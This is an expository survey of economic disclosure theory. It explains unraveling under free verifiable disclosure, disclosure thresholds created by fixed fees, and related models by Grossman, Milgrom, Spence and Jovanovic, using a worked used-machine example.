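# Costly disclosure of verifiable scores: unraveling, thresholds and fees

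## The seller, the score and the buyer's inference

Disclosure theory is the branch of economics that studies what people reveal when they hold evidence and nobody can make them show it. The usual setting is a sale in which the seller knows more than the buyers about the quality of what is on offer and can choose whether to prove it. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, argued that if proof costs nothing, sellers will show all of it, good and bad, because buyers treat silence as bad news. Boyan Jovanovic and Robert Verrecchia soon added a cost of showing proof to the same simple game, and in their models only sellers with good enough news show it.

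Suppose the owner of a used milling machine wants to sell it. An inspector has given the owner a score for the machine between 0 and 100, which buyers haven't seen. For a fee, the inspector will certify the score to buyers. Buyers who know the score will pay that amount (in thousands of dollars, say), so a machine with a certified score of 63 sells for 63 and leaves the owner with 63 minus the fee. The owner can instead keep quiet and take whatever buyers will pay for a machine without a certificate. That price depends on which owners the buyers expect to keep quiet, and an owner's choice to keep quiet depends on that price, so most of the theory is about working out the two together.

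### The order of play

The game has four steps. Chance draws a score, s, from a distribution that everyone knows. Only the seller sees the score. The seller then either pays the disclosure fee, c, to show the score to buyers or stays silent at no cost. Finally, several buyers compete for the machine and bid the price up to the machine's expected value, given what they have seen. At a lower price, another buyer could bid more and still expect a profit; at a higher price, the winner would lose money on average.

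Under the model's assumptions, the seller sells whether or not they disclose the score, and cares only about the price minus any disclosure fee. The fee is the same for every score. Buyers know the fee and know that the seller has a score to disclose.

The fee is also for showing the score, not for finding it out. *How to Sell Hard Information* (Haghpanah, Ali and colleagues, 2020) studies a seller who starts out knowing no more than the buyers and faces both charges: a testing fee to have the asset examined, then a disclosure fee to show the result. The seller pays the nonrefundable testing fee before learning the score, so once the inspection has happened, as it has in the machine case, only the disclosure fee affects whether the seller shows the score.

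As a standard example, suppose the machines' scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. The average machine is then worth 50. Machines below any cut-off are worth half the cut-off on average, so those that score under 40 average 20. Machines above a cut-off are worth, on average, the midpoint between it and 100.

### Evidence, talk and signals

The certified score is verifiable information, which economists also call hard information or evidence. Its holder can withhold it but cannot falsify it. In *From Design to Disclosure*, Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) describe a sender who must tell the truth but not necessarily all of it. Formally, the sender may present any set of possibilities that includes the true one. The owner of a machine that scored 63 could then prove that it scored 63, or that it scored at least 50, but not that it scored 80. In the machine game, the seller can only show the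 certificate, which gives the exact score, or stay silent. Games of this kind are usually called *persuasion games*, which *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008) defines as games in which sellers provide verifiable information to influence what buyers do.

This reasoning works only if someone vouches for the evidence. In *Essays on Disclosure* (2001), a survey of the accounting literature, Verrecchia observes that modelers usually justify assuming truthful reporting by pointing to lawsuits and damaged careers. That justification is fairly convincing for figures that audited accounts will later corroborate, but less so for forecasts. Some knowledge cannot be verified at all. In *The Real Costs of Disclosure* (2013), Edmans, Heinle and Huang give the example of a company that can prove its earnings but not the quality of its corporate culture.

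Without a certificate, the owner could only make unverified claims. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, define cheap talk as statements that do not directly affect anyone's payoff. Such statements may be false, but they can still be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests align. In one of their examples, a company has a demanding job and an undemanding one to fill. An able applicant would be bored in the undemanding job, and a less able one would be overwhelmed in the demanding job. The applicant therefore has no reason to lie about her ability, and the company has no reason to doubt her. Farrell and Rabin then suppose that she wants the demanding job whatever her ability. A weak applicant would now make the same claim as a strong one, so the company would learn nothing from it.

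The machine's owner is like the second applicant, because every owner wants buyers to think the score is high. If buyers paid 90 to anyone who said "it scored 90", all owners would say it, and buyers would pay 90 for machines worth 50 on average.

Spending money is another way to be believed. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, imagined two groups of workers, one producing 1 for an employer and the other producing 2. The employer can see how much education each worker has but not which group the worker belongs to. Education adds nothing to output in this example, and y units cost a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else. A less productive worker would keep 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 after buying the education, less than the 1 available without it. A more productive worker would keep 2 − 0.75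 = 1.25, so buying is worthwhile. Only the more productive workers therefore buy the education, and the employer infers each worker's productivity correctly. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units would have the same effect.

In Spence's model, the expense itself is the signal, and it works only because it is greater for less productive workers. If the cost were the same for everyone, everyone would make the same choice and employers would learn nothing from it. A disclosure fee is the same for every owner, so paying it proves nothing by itself. If publicly burning 20 raised a machine's price by more than 20, every owner would do it. Buyers respond to the score on the certificate, so an owner who pays to certify a score of 10 shows them only that the machine scored 10.

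### The non-disclosure price and equilibrium

Call the price of a machine without a certificate the non-disclosure price, and write it p₀. Once the seller knows p₀ the decision is simple. Showing the score leaves s − c and silence leaves p₀, so the seller discloses when

s − c ≥ p₀, that is, when s ≥ p₀ + c.

The threshold, τ, is p₀ + c. Sellers with scores at or above it disclose, and those with lower scores stay silent. A seller exactly at the threshold is indifferent and discloses by convention. This step doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution. Each extra point of score adds a point to the price of a certified machine and nothing to p₀, so with a flat fee the sellers who disclose are always those with the highest scores.

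Buyers, for their part, have to get p₀ right. It should equal the average score of the sellers who stay silent:

p₀ = E[s | s < τ],

where E[ ] stands for an average and the bar means "given that". Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, define an equilibrium in just these terms, as a non-disclosure price and a threshold that fit each other.

Suppose the fee is 20 and buyers start by offering 50 for an uncertified machine, because that is what the average machine is worth. Only owners with scores of 70 or more will then pay for a certificate. The uncertified machines score below 70 and average 35, so buyers overpay by 15 on average and will not keep offering 50. If they offer 20 instead, the threshold falls to 40, and machines below it average 20, which is what buyers are paying. An owner with a score of 39 gets 20 without certifying and would keep only 19 after the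 fee, while an owner with a score of 41 keeps 21 by certifying. Neither buyers nor owners can gain by acting differently, so a price of 20 and a threshold of 40 form an equilibrium.

The technical name is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Ali and colleagues spell out its conditions: the sender chooses the best available disclosure, the receiver responds as well as possible given their beliefs, and those beliefs never contradict the evidence and follow from Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new information. In the machine market, buyers apply the rule to an uncertified machine by taking the known spread of scores, removing the ones whose owners would have disclosed, and averaging the rest. If every owner discloses, buyers expect never to meet an uncertified machine, and there are no scores left to average. The theorist then has to specify separately what buyers would believe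 if they did meet one, and the argument for full disclosure uses that belief.

Buyers can make this inference from experience instead of calculating it. Spence thought of equilibrium as a set of self-confirming beliefs. Employers hire based on their beliefs, watch how the recruits perform, and find no reason to change their minds. A dealer who has bought a few hundred uncertified machines could arrive at 20 in the same way.

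### Why prices must average out

In the equilibrium just described, 60 percent of owners disclose. Their scores run from 40 to 100, so they receive 70 on average. The other 40 percent receive 20 each. The average price over all owners is

0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 20 = 42 + 8 = 50,

which is also the average value of the machines. Had the threshold been 80, a fifth of the owners would have received 90 on average and the rest 40 each, and 18 + 32 is again 50. An owner who discloses is paid the machine's own value. Silent owners are each paid the average of their group, so what the owner of a 35 loses by accepting 20, the owners of worse machines gain. Haghpanah and colleagues rely on the general form of this identity: whatever the test, the fees and the equilibrium, the price that a seller can expect before learning the score equals the expected value of the asset.

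Disclosure moves money from some sellers to others without raising their total revenue, and any fees come out of that fixed total. If the fee is 20 and 60 percent of sellers pay it, fees average 12 per seller, leaving sellers an average of 38 out of 50.

The identity depends on buyers having correct beliefs. In the earlier example, buyers offered 50 for every uncertified machine. The 30 percent of owners who disclosed received 85 on average and the other 70 percent received 50, so the average price was 60.5. Buyers therefore overpaid by an average of 10.5 per machine.

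### What the fee stands for

The simplest interpretation of c is the inspector's charge. Similarly, a company that wants to publish a figure about itself may have to pay staff to prepare it and an auditor to check it. Disclosure can also be costly without any payment, because of how other people use the information. A detailed inspection report might show a rival workshop how the owner had modified the machine. Accountants call such information proprietary. *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures* defines this as information whose disclosure reduces the present value of the firm's cash flows. Verrecchia considers the proprietary cost "arguably the most compelling" of the costs that could keep information hidden. *Disclosure under Noisy Information Processing* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) also treats it as the main case and gives preparation, audit and certification fees as alternative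 interpretations.

The seller's decision is the same under every reading, since disclosure always leaves the seller with s − c. The readings differ in where the money goes. A certifier's fee is revenue for the certifier, while the harm done by a rival is a loss that nobody collects as a fee, even if the rival profits from it. The price can also differ. Investors who buy shares in a company that disclosure has damaged take on the damage, so they pay s − c. The buyer of a certified machine pays s, and the owner pays the inspector's fee.

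Some economists, including Edmans and colleagues, doubt that these costs amount to much. They argue that sending information to shareholders was expensive when it meant printing and postage, but electronic communication has made it cheap. Producing the information costs little extra when the firm already compiles it for tax or internal use. Harm from rivals is plausible if the firm discloses the progress of a patent application, but much less so if it discloses an earnings figure. They do think disclosure can be costly in another way, because managers whom investors judge on hard numbers may cut worthwhile investments that the numbers do not capture.

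Attempts to measure the costs give this view partial support. Liu-Watts (2016), in *A Back-of-the-Envelope Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, examined companies whose managers publish earnings forecasts and found a positive cost for only about two in ten. Among those companies, the median cost was about two percent of the previous period's assets, which is not negligible. Cheynel and Liu-Watts (2020), in *A simple structural estimator of disclosure costs*, found higher costs where companies faced more existing or potential competition, as expected under the proprietary reading. *Random Disclosure Costs*, which also uses managers' forecasts, reports that costs are high on average and vary widely from firm to firm.

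Researchers inferred all of these figures by observing what companies disclose and how often, then calculating the cost that would explain that behavior if the theory were true. More direct tests, which compare disclosure with outside measures of how much rivals threaten a firm, have not found a consistent relationship, as Bertomeu and colleagues acknowledge in their work on noisy processing. The doubt is therefore serious where c stands for commercial harm that nobody can observe, but much weaker where c is a certifier's fee, which the seller can find on a price list.

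## Why free disclosure leads to full disclosure

### The price of silence falls to zero

Suppose the inspector certifies scores for free, so c = 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that only five scores are possible (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100), that each is equally likely, and that one owner has each score.

If all five owners stayed silent, buyers would pay the average, 50. The owner of the 100 would do better by showing the certificate, and so would the owner of the 75. Once those two have disclosed, the silent machines score 0, 25 and 50, and buyers who realize this will pay only 25 for one of them. That is too little for the owner of the 50, who until then had nothing to gain from disclosing. Owners keep leaving until only the worst machine remains:

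| Scores still silent | Non-disclosure price | Owners who gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

The owner of the 0 gets nothing with or without a certificate and may as well stay silent. Buyers know the score anyway, so economists still call the outcome full disclosure. They call the process *unraveling*: each group of silent sellers loses its best members, which makes silence worse for the next best. (In the table, owners who would get the same price either way stay silent. If they disclosed, as the earlier convention has it, the price would drop from 50 straight to 12.5 and still end at 0.)

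The rounds are steps in the reasoning, and the market need not go through them. Buyers who can follow the argument to its end offer 0 for an uncertified machine from the start, and owners who expect that offer certify at once.

This happens even when bad machines are rare. Suppose 96 percent of machines score 100 and 1 percent have each of the other four scores. The average machine is then worth 97.5, so the owner of a perfect one gains only 2.5 by certifying. But certifying costs nothing, so all the owners of perfect machines do it, and the remaining uncertified machines average 37.5. The owners of the 75s and 50s certify next, the price of an uncertified machine falls to 12.5, and then the owners of the 25s certify too.

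When scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100, each round halves the price, from 50 to 25 to 12.5 and so on, without ever quite reaching zero. A different argument avoids the rounds altogether. With no fee, the threshold equals the non-disclosure price, so the equilibrium condition becomes

p₀ = E[s | s < p₀].

The right-hand side is an average of numbers that are all smaller than p₀, so it is also smaller than p₀. The equation therefore has no solution in which some sellers score below p₀ and stay silent. Smith uses this contradiction in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* to prove that full disclosure is the only equilibrium. The lecture illustrates this with students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only those with at least 3.8 report their grades, the silent ones average 2.9. Everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 then wants to report, and the average of the rest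 drops to 2.45.

Full disclosure can last only if buyers would assume that an uncertified machine has the lowest possible score. If they were willing to pay 10 for one, every owner with a score below 10 would hide the certificate, and buyers would soon be paying 10 for machines worth 5 on average. Bertomeu and colleagues also use this most pessimistic belief to sustain full disclosure.

### Lemons, takeover bids and boxes of apples

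The argument grew out of George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market, in which buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones ("lemons") and pay a price that reflects average quality. That price is too low for the owners of good cars, so they keep them, and the average quality of the cars on sale falls. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if owners of above-average goods can get them certified instead of withdrawing them. Using examples from the labor market, Viscusi found that certification spreads from the highest quality down, much as good sellers leave in the lemons model. According to Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, this note was the first to use the word "unraveling". Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, list it both among the origins of the full-disclosure result and among the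 models in which people withhold mediocre news because sending a message is costly.

Grossman and Hart (1980), in *Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids*, applied the reasoning to the stock market. They analyzed tender offers, in which a bidder offers to buy a company's shares from its shareholders and must by law state the purpose of the purchase. Grossman later described the 1981 full-disclosure theorem as a generalization of their result. Dranove and Jin also credit Grossman and Hart with showing that only sellers above some quality threshold disclose when disclosure is costly.

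The general theorem appears in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981). Grossman thought the case of many competing sellers "reasonably obvious", since a good seller whom buyers mistake for a bad one can prove the difference and charge more. The surprising case was a monopolist selling a new product to people who have not dealt with the firm before and will not again. Such a firm has a strong incentive to mislead, and there is no better rival to expose it.

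Grossman's example is a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples, and the seller knows exactly how many. The seller can write a vague label or none at all, but can't lie. If the label says "at least six", buyers conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with more than six could have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, they conclude that a box with no label is empty. They don't need to see a rival's box, because they can compare the label with what the same seller would have written on a fuller box. They also don't need past experience of how labels relate to contents, a point Grossman calls essential.

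The proof works by contradiction. Suppose a seller's best choice is to make the same statement about a good product as about a bad one. Buyers cannot tell which they are getting, so they will pay something between what the two are worth. That is less than the good product is worth, so the seller could earn more by proving its quality. The statement was therefore not the seller's best choice.

The argument depends on a law against lying, but Grossman concluded that if disclosure is free, a further law requiring sellers to disclose adds nothing. A broad one might even do harm. Companies issuing shares must disclose every material fact, and Grossman argued that fear of lawsuits leads them to publish so much that investors struggle to find what matters. But he also pointed out that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and that readers should treat the policy conclusion "with extreme caution".

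### Warranties as a substitute for proof

Some sellers cannot prove quality at a reasonable cost. In Grossman's example, a doctor might have to put a patient through years of medical training to explain a contribution to the study of ulcers. But buyers may be able to observe an outcome later, such as whether a car breaks down, and the seller can promise to pay if it does.

Suppose a car is worth 100 to a buyer if it runs and 40 if it breaks down. A full warranty pays 60 after a breakdown, so the buyer ends up with 100 either way and will pay 100 without knowing how reliable the car is. A seller whose car has a 10 percent chance of breaking down expects to pay out 6 and keep 94. If the chance is 50 percent, the seller expects to pay out 30 and keep 70. In both cases the seller expects to keep what the car is worth on average without the warranty.

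Suppose a seller offers a car for 90 with no warranty. The seller of the 94 car would not make this offer, because selling with a full warranty brings in more. Only someone whose car is worth less than 90 would gain from it, so buyers should refuse. At any price, a seller gains by dropping the warranty only if the car is worth less than that price. Buyers therefore treat a missing warranty as they treat a missing label. In Grossman's model, buyers also dislike risk, which makes the full warranty more attractive, and how they drive does not affect the chance of a breakdown.

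Sellers of every quality offer the same full warranty, so buyers never learn how good the product was, and they don't need to. In signaling through education, by contrast, good and bad workers choose different amounts of education, so employers can tell them apart. Grossman said he was surprised that warranties are not more common. For example, people can buy insurance against theft, but not from the company that sells them a burglar alarm.

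### Milgrom's sales encounter

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, derived full disclosure with an argument described in a footnote as essentially the same as Grossman's. Milgrom is more explicit about what the buyer believes after each thing the salesman might say.

A salesman offers a product of unknown quality, θ, at a fixed price, p, per unit. The buyer chooses how many units, q, to buy, and gets

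θF(q) − pq,

where F(q) rises with q but ever more slowly, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. The better the buyer expects the product to be, the more units the buyer orders. The salesman's commission rises with the number sold. Quantity therefore does the job here that price does in the machine market.

The salesman has N pieces of data about the product, written together as x. He reports a set S of possible values of x. The set must include the true value, so his report can be vague but not false. Reporting the set of all possible values is the same as saying nothing.

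After hearing S, the buyer knows that the data lie in S but may conclude more. If a salesman says that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer might suspect that it does not exceed the standard by much. Milgrom calls this conclusion the buyer's conjecture, c(S), and requires the buyer to have one for every report the salesman could make, including reports that no salesman ever makes.

That requirement rules out an outcome that would otherwise contradict the theorem. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in game theory, neither side can gain by changing only its own behavior. Suppose the buyer ignores all reports and orders the quantity that suits an average product, while the salesman says nothing informative. The salesman gains nothing by being precise because the buyer ignores him, and the buyer loses nothing by ignoring uninformative reports. This is therefore a Nash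 equilibrium in which the buyer learns nothing. In the machine market, buyers would pay 50 for every machine, even one whose owner shows a certificate for 100.

Milgrom considered it unreasonable that a buyer would ignore a precise report if one actually arrived. The solution was to use *sequential equilibrium*, a stricter concept that David Kreps and Robert Wilson had recently introduced. In the sales encounter it has three conditions:

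1. After every possible report, the buyer orders the quantity that is best given the conjecture.
2. Whatever the data are, the salesman chooses the true report that sells the most.
3. For any report that the salesman does make in equilibrium, the conjecture consists of exactly those data that would lead the salesman to make it.

A Nash equilibrium applies the first condition only to reports that the salesman actually makes. The inattentive buyer satisfies this weaker requirement because the salesman never makes a precise report. But the buyer fails the stricter requirement, which applies to every report the salesman could make, because a buyer who sees proof of excellent quality does better by ordering more.

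### The proof of Proposition 6

Milgrom shows in Proposition 6 that in every sequential equilibrium of this game the salesman discloses fully, meaning that his reports hide nothing that matters to the buyer's decision. The proof has three steps, which are easiest to follow in the machine market. Let π(s) be the price that an owner with score s receives in equilibrium, whether that owner shows the score, says something vague or says nothing.

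First, no owner receives less than the machine's score. Any owner could show the certificate and receive s, and would do so if not showing it paid less. So π(s) ≥ s for every s.

Second, the average price equals the average score, E[π(s)] = E[s], by the earlier identity, which holds for any fee and any threshold. This is still true when owners make vague reports, because buyers with correct beliefs pay each owner the average score of all owners who make the same report.

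Third, if no price is below its score and the average price equals the average score, no price can be above its score either. So π(s) = s for every possible score.

The prices of the five machines must be at least 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, and they must average 50, so they add up to 250. The five minimum prices already add up to 250, so no machine can sell for more than its minimum. If the machines worth 0 and 25 both sold for 12.5, the owner of the second would lose the 12.5 that the owner of the first gained, and would therefore disclose.

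Milgrom's own proof runs through the buyer's estimates of quality instead of prices. Write r(x) for the report the salesman makes when the data are x. The salesman could always have reported x exactly, so the chosen report must sell at least as much, which means that it leaves the buyer with at least as high an estimate:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)].

The left side is the quality the data indicate, and the right side is the average quality over all data that would have led to the same report. Averaged over all possible data, both sides equal E[θ], the quality the buyer expected before hearing anything. Since one side is never smaller than the other and their averages are the same, the two sides must be equal.

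This argument doesn't use rounds or assume anything about the shape of the distribution. The theorem establishes how much buyers learn, but not which words the owner will use. An owner with a score of 63 might say "at least 63" and leave buyers to infer that the score is exactly 63.

Milgrom adds that in equilibrium the buyer interprets any report in the worst way consistent with it, which he calls extreme skepticism. This requires that a worst interpretation exist. If scores had no lower limit, no belief about a silent seller could be pessimistic enough, and Milgrom notes in a footnote that the game would have no sequential equilibrium.

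### When the buyer can absorb only a few facts

Real salesmen rarely recite everything they know, and real buyers could not take it all in. Milgrom therefore considered a second version of the game, in which the buyer can absorb only k of the salesman's N observations. The observations are independent draws from a distribution that depends on quality, and a higher observation is always better news. In symbols, if f(x | θ) is the likelihood of observing x when quality is θ, the ratio

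f(x | θ₂) / f(x | θ₁)

rises with x whenever θ₂ is greater than θ₁. A higher observation then shifts the odds toward higher quality, whatever the buyer believed beforehand.

This game has an equilibrium in which the salesman always reports the k most favorable observations (Proposition 7). The buyer assumes that each withheld observation is no better than the worst one reported. If the salesman reports fewer than k, the buyer assumes the worst possible value for every observation left out.

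A simplified example shows why the salesman picks the best facts. Suppose a machine has two parts with independent scores, each spread evenly from 0 to 100. The machine is worth the average of the two scores, but the certificate has room for only one. (In Milgrom's model the observations are evidence about a single underlying quality, not components of it.) An owner whose parts score 80 and 50 shows the 80. Buyers infer that the other part scores between 0 and 80, or 40 on average, and pay 60. If the owner showed the 50 instead, buyers would estimate the other part at 25 on average and pay only 37.5. Showing the lower score reduces the price both directly and by lowering buyers' estimate of the part they cannot see.

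Buyers in this example are as skeptical as the situation allows, but they still don't learn everything. An owner whose parts both score 80 has a machine worth 80, and an owner whose parts score 80 and 0 has a machine worth 40, yet both get 60. Skeptical buyers produce full disclosure only when the seller can tell them everything relevant. Proposition 7 is also a weaker kind of result than Proposition 6, since it shows that such an equilibrium exists but not that every equilibrium looks like this.

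### What the proof assumes

These games are fairly called *persuasion* games, but the seller can do very little persuading. The three-step proof rules out even that, using six premises.

- Buyers know that the seller has the score. Every silent seller is then someone who chose silence. Milgrom's buyer can even verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom suggested a model in which the buyer cannot tell how many facts the salesman holds, but did not pursue it.
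- Disclosure is free. The first step needs an owner who shows a score of s to keep all of s, whereas a fee would leave only s − c.
- Reports cannot be false. Otherwise buyers would have no reason to pay 100 for a certificate that says 100, and a good owner could not escape a low price by showing one.
- Every seller wants buyers to think that the score is higher. A seller who preferred to seem mediocre might accept a price below the machine's worth.
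- Buyers draw the inference. The second step relies on it, because it requires the price of an uncertified machine to match the average of those actually on sale. If buyers went on paying 50, the owners of the 0, the 25 and the 50 could all stay silent, and the five prices would add up to 325 instead of 250.
- Buyers compete, so that a machine sells for what they believe it is worth. A lone buyer with the upper hand could offer 60 for a machine with a certified score of 100.

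Statements of the theorem often mention only some of these conditions. For example, *Information Divergence and Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information* (2026) names free disclosure and a sender known to be informed, and attributes the rest to skepticism about silence.

The last premise matters less than the others. Milgrom's game has a single buyer facing a fixed price, and Grossman's monopolist charges the most that a consumer will pay. In both, the seller's reward rises with the buyer's estimate of quality, which is enough for the argument to hold. The second step then averages the buyer's estimates instead of the payments. If beliefs are correct, the estimates must match true quality on average, even when the payments do not.

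Dranove and Jin list more assumptions, including that consumers are alike, that quality varies along a single dimension, and that competing sellers do not react strategically to one another. The single-dimension assumption is less restrictive than it sounds. Grossman's products have many characteristics and Milgrom's salesman has many facts, but the theorem still holds because all buyers would rank the possible products in the same order. If some buyers wanted a heavy machine and others a light one, they would disagree about which product was worst, and silence would no longer have one obvious interpretation. Dranove and Jin regard several of these assumptions as strong, and are not surprised that voluntary disclosure is incomplete in many markets.

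## How a fixed fee produces a disclosure threshold

The premise that proof is free fails most obviously in practice, since inspectors and auditors charge for their work. Suppose the inspector now charges 10 for a certificate and the other five premises still hold. Buyers are still skeptical, but some owners keep their scores hidden.

### Why the best sellers are the ones who disclose

Each extra point of score adds one point to s − c, the owner's payoff from certifying, and leaves p₀, the price of an uncertified machine, unchanged. So if a certificate is worth buying for a machine that scores 63, it is also worth buying for any machine with a higher score. Every equilibrium therefore has a threshold, whatever the value of p₀.

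The threshold cannot be at the lowest value, where every owner would pay to disclose. The owner of a machine worth 3 would pay 10 to prove its value and lose 7. Staying silent would be better, because no buyer can think a machine is worth less than 0. More generally, Bertomeu and colleagues show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that if the lowest possible value is 0, everyone can disclose in equilibrium only if nobody's cost exceeds their value.

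The ordering depends on the fee being flat. If certificates cost enough more for better machines, the owner of the machine scoring 64 might stay silent while the owner of the one scoring 63 disclosed.

### The indifference condition

The two equilibrium conditions given earlier, for the threshold and for the non-disclosure price, combine into

τ − c = E[s | s < τ],

which is easier to interpret after a rearrangement:

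τ − E[s | s < τ] = c.

The left-hand side is the *threshold gap*, δ(τ). It is the amount an owner at the threshold would lose by staying silent, because buyers would average that machine with worse ones. In equilibrium this loss equals the fee. Owners just below the threshold would also pay to disclose if the loss were larger, and owners just above it would stay silent if the loss were smaller.

In the standard example the average score below τ is τ/2, so the gap is also τ/2 and

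τ = 2c.

A fee of 10 gives a threshold of 20 and a non-disclosure price of 10, and four-fifths of owners disclose.

If the lowest score is not zero, the threshold is 2c above it. For example, the grade averages of Smith's students run evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If the fee for reporting a grade is worth 0.1 grade points, students below 2.2 don't report their grades, and employers assume that a student who doesn't report has a 2.1.

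Smith also proves that a threshold exists for any continuous distribution with a lowest and a highest score, provided the fee is not too large. At the lowest score the gap is zero, because there are no lower scores to bring down the average. At the highest score the gap is that score minus the overall average, which is 100 − 50 = 50 for the machines. The gap changes continuously in between, so it must equal a fee of 10, or any other fee below 50, at some score. Some distributions have several such scores, but an even spread has only one.

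No owner certifies if the fee is above 50. When nobody certifies, buyers pay 50 for every machine, so the owner of a machine worth 100 could raise its price by 50 by proving its quality. Every other owner would gain less. At a fee of exactly 50, even the owner of the best machine has nothing to gain from certifying.

Silence by everyone is an equilibrium if the fee is at least the difference in value between the best machine and the average one, which can be small. In the earlier example, where 96 percent of machines scored 100, the average machine was worth 97.5, so a fee of 2.5 is enough, although that market also has an equilibrium in which nearly everyone discloses.

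### A cascade that stops

Suppose again that scores are evenly spread, with a fee of 10 and every owner silent at first. In each round, buyers pay the average value of the silent machines, and owners disclose if their score is at least 10 above that price.

| Scores still silent | Non-disclosure price | New threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 60 |
| 0 to 60 | 30 | 40 |
| 0 to 40 | 20 | 30 |
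| 0 to 30 | 15 | 25 |
| 0 to 25 | 12.5 | 22.5 |
| 0 to 22.5 | 11.25 | 21.25 |

The threshold starts at 60, and each round moves it halfway to 20, so it falls to 40, 30, 25 and then 22.5. It never falls below 20, so owners with scores below 20 never disclose.

Unraveling stops because the gain from certifying shrinks as the best silent score falls. Without a fee, a gain of one cent was enough to keep it going, but now the gain must cover the fee of 10. Before the fee, certifying raises the price of the best silent machine by half its score. The gain is 30 at a score of 60, 15 at a score of 30, and exactly 10 at a score of 20. If everyone with a score above 12 had disclosed, the owner of the machine scoring 12 would have to pay 10 to raise its price from 6 to 12.

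The cascade can also run upward. Suppose buyers begin with Milgrom's extreme skepticism and offer 0 for an uncertified machine. Owners with scores below 10 still won't certify, since the fee is more than the machine is worth. Their machines average 5, so competing buyers bid the price up to 5. That raises the threshold to 15 and the average silent score to 7.5, which raises the threshold again to 17.5, and so on toward 20. An offer of 0 was correct when disclosure was free, because only worthless machines went uncertified, but it is too low when the fee is 10.

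A fee does not always stop unraveling. If the owners of the five machines that scored 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 must each pay 10 to certify, all but the lowest scorer still do. When only the machines that scored 0 and 25 remain uncertified, each would sell for 12.5. The owner of the machine that scored 25 would keep 15 after certifying, so that owner discloses too, and buyers can work out every score. That owner stays silent only if the fee exceeds 12.5.

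Small fees have no such effect on what buyers learn there because the scores are far apart. When scores run continuously down to a lowest one, the gap between the best silent machine and the average silent machine shrinks toward zero as more machines disclose, so it eventually falls below any fee. The gap also shrinks toward zero in the lower tail of the normal distribution, which Verrecchia used. Bertomeu and colleagues note in their work on noisy processing that disclosure in Verrecchia's model is partial at every positive cost.

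### The step of Milgrom's proof that fails

With a fee, the first step of the proof of Milgrom's theorem no longer holds. An owner who can show the certificate for free is sure of receiving at least s, but an owner who must pay c to show it can guarantee only s − c.

The second step still holds, since the average price still equals the average score. In the third step, the guaranteed amounts used to add up to all the money buyers paid, so no one could receive more. They now fall short by an average of 10 per machine, which makes it possible for some scores to stay hidden.

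With a threshold of 20, the owner of a machine worth 18 gets 8 less than its value. In Milgrom's proof, this owner would show the certificate and recover the 8, but showing it now costs 10. The owner of a machine worth 4 gets 6 more than its value.

The shorter proof of full disclosure fails in a similar way. It used the fact that p₀ cannot equal the average of scores that are all below p₀. With a fee the condition becomes

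p₀ = E[s | s < p₀ + c].

The average now includes scores up to c above p₀, so the contradiction no longer arises. For example, scores from 0 to 20 can average 10.

This assumes that an owner can only certify or stay silent. Bertomeu and colleagues show in *Random Disclosure Costs* that a third option can restore full disclosure. Suppose owners can also publicly spend money on something that proves nothing, such as a cheap inspection that nobody trusts. In one equilibrium, the owner of a machine that scored 7 spends 7. Buyers infer the score and pay 7 for the machine, which leaves the owner with nothing. Spending 3 would bring in 3 and also leave nothing, so the owner has no reason to imitate an owner with a different score. Owners with scores above 10 buy certificates, and buyers learn every score despite the fee.

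This is an exception to the threshold result, but a fragile one. Owners with scores below 10 all end up with nothing, whereas each would have 10 in the threshold equilibrium. Because they are indifferent, they have no positive incentive to spend the amount this outcome requires. Bertomeu and colleagues doubt that sellers would coordinate on such an expensive outcome.

### Jovanovic's product market

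Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, asked whether a free market gives businesses enough reason to reveal the quality of what they sell. In the model, disclosure is costly, and sellers whose quality falls below a threshold stay silent. Celik (2014), in *A More General Framework to Analyze Whether Voluntary Disclosure is Insufficient*, explains that models of this period assumed each consumer wants one unit and all would pay the same amount for a given quality. Consumers therefore buy the same quantity whatever they learn, so disclosure changes only what each seller is paid, and its cost is a pure expense.

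Jovanovic concluded that sellers disclose more than is socially optimal, but warned that the results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent quality.

The inspector's fee fits this setting well. In *Costly Evidence and Discretionary Disclosure* (2022), the sender either pays a certifier to verify an estimate or leaves it uncertified. That sender also decides beforehand what to investigate, whereas the machine's owner already has a score.

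The threshold does not depend on each consumer buying exactly one unit. Celik analyzes a monopolist whose customer buys more when the product seems better. As a numerical case, let quality, θ, range evenly from 0 to 1, let production cost nothing, and suppose that a customer who expects quality θ buys 1 + θ − p units at price p. The seller's best price is (1 + θ)/2, which earns a profit of

(1 + θ)²/4.

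Suppose disclosure costs 0.13. A seller with quality 0.4 can disclose and earn 0.49 − 0.13 = 0.36. If sellers below 0.4 stay silent, a customer who hears nothing expects quality 0.2, and the seller also earns 0.36 by staying silent, so the threshold is 0.4. Profit is not proportional to quality here, but it rises with the customer's estimate of quality, which is enough for the threshold argument. If disclosure costs more than 0.4375, nobody discloses, because even a seller with perfect quality could gain no more than 0.4375 from it.

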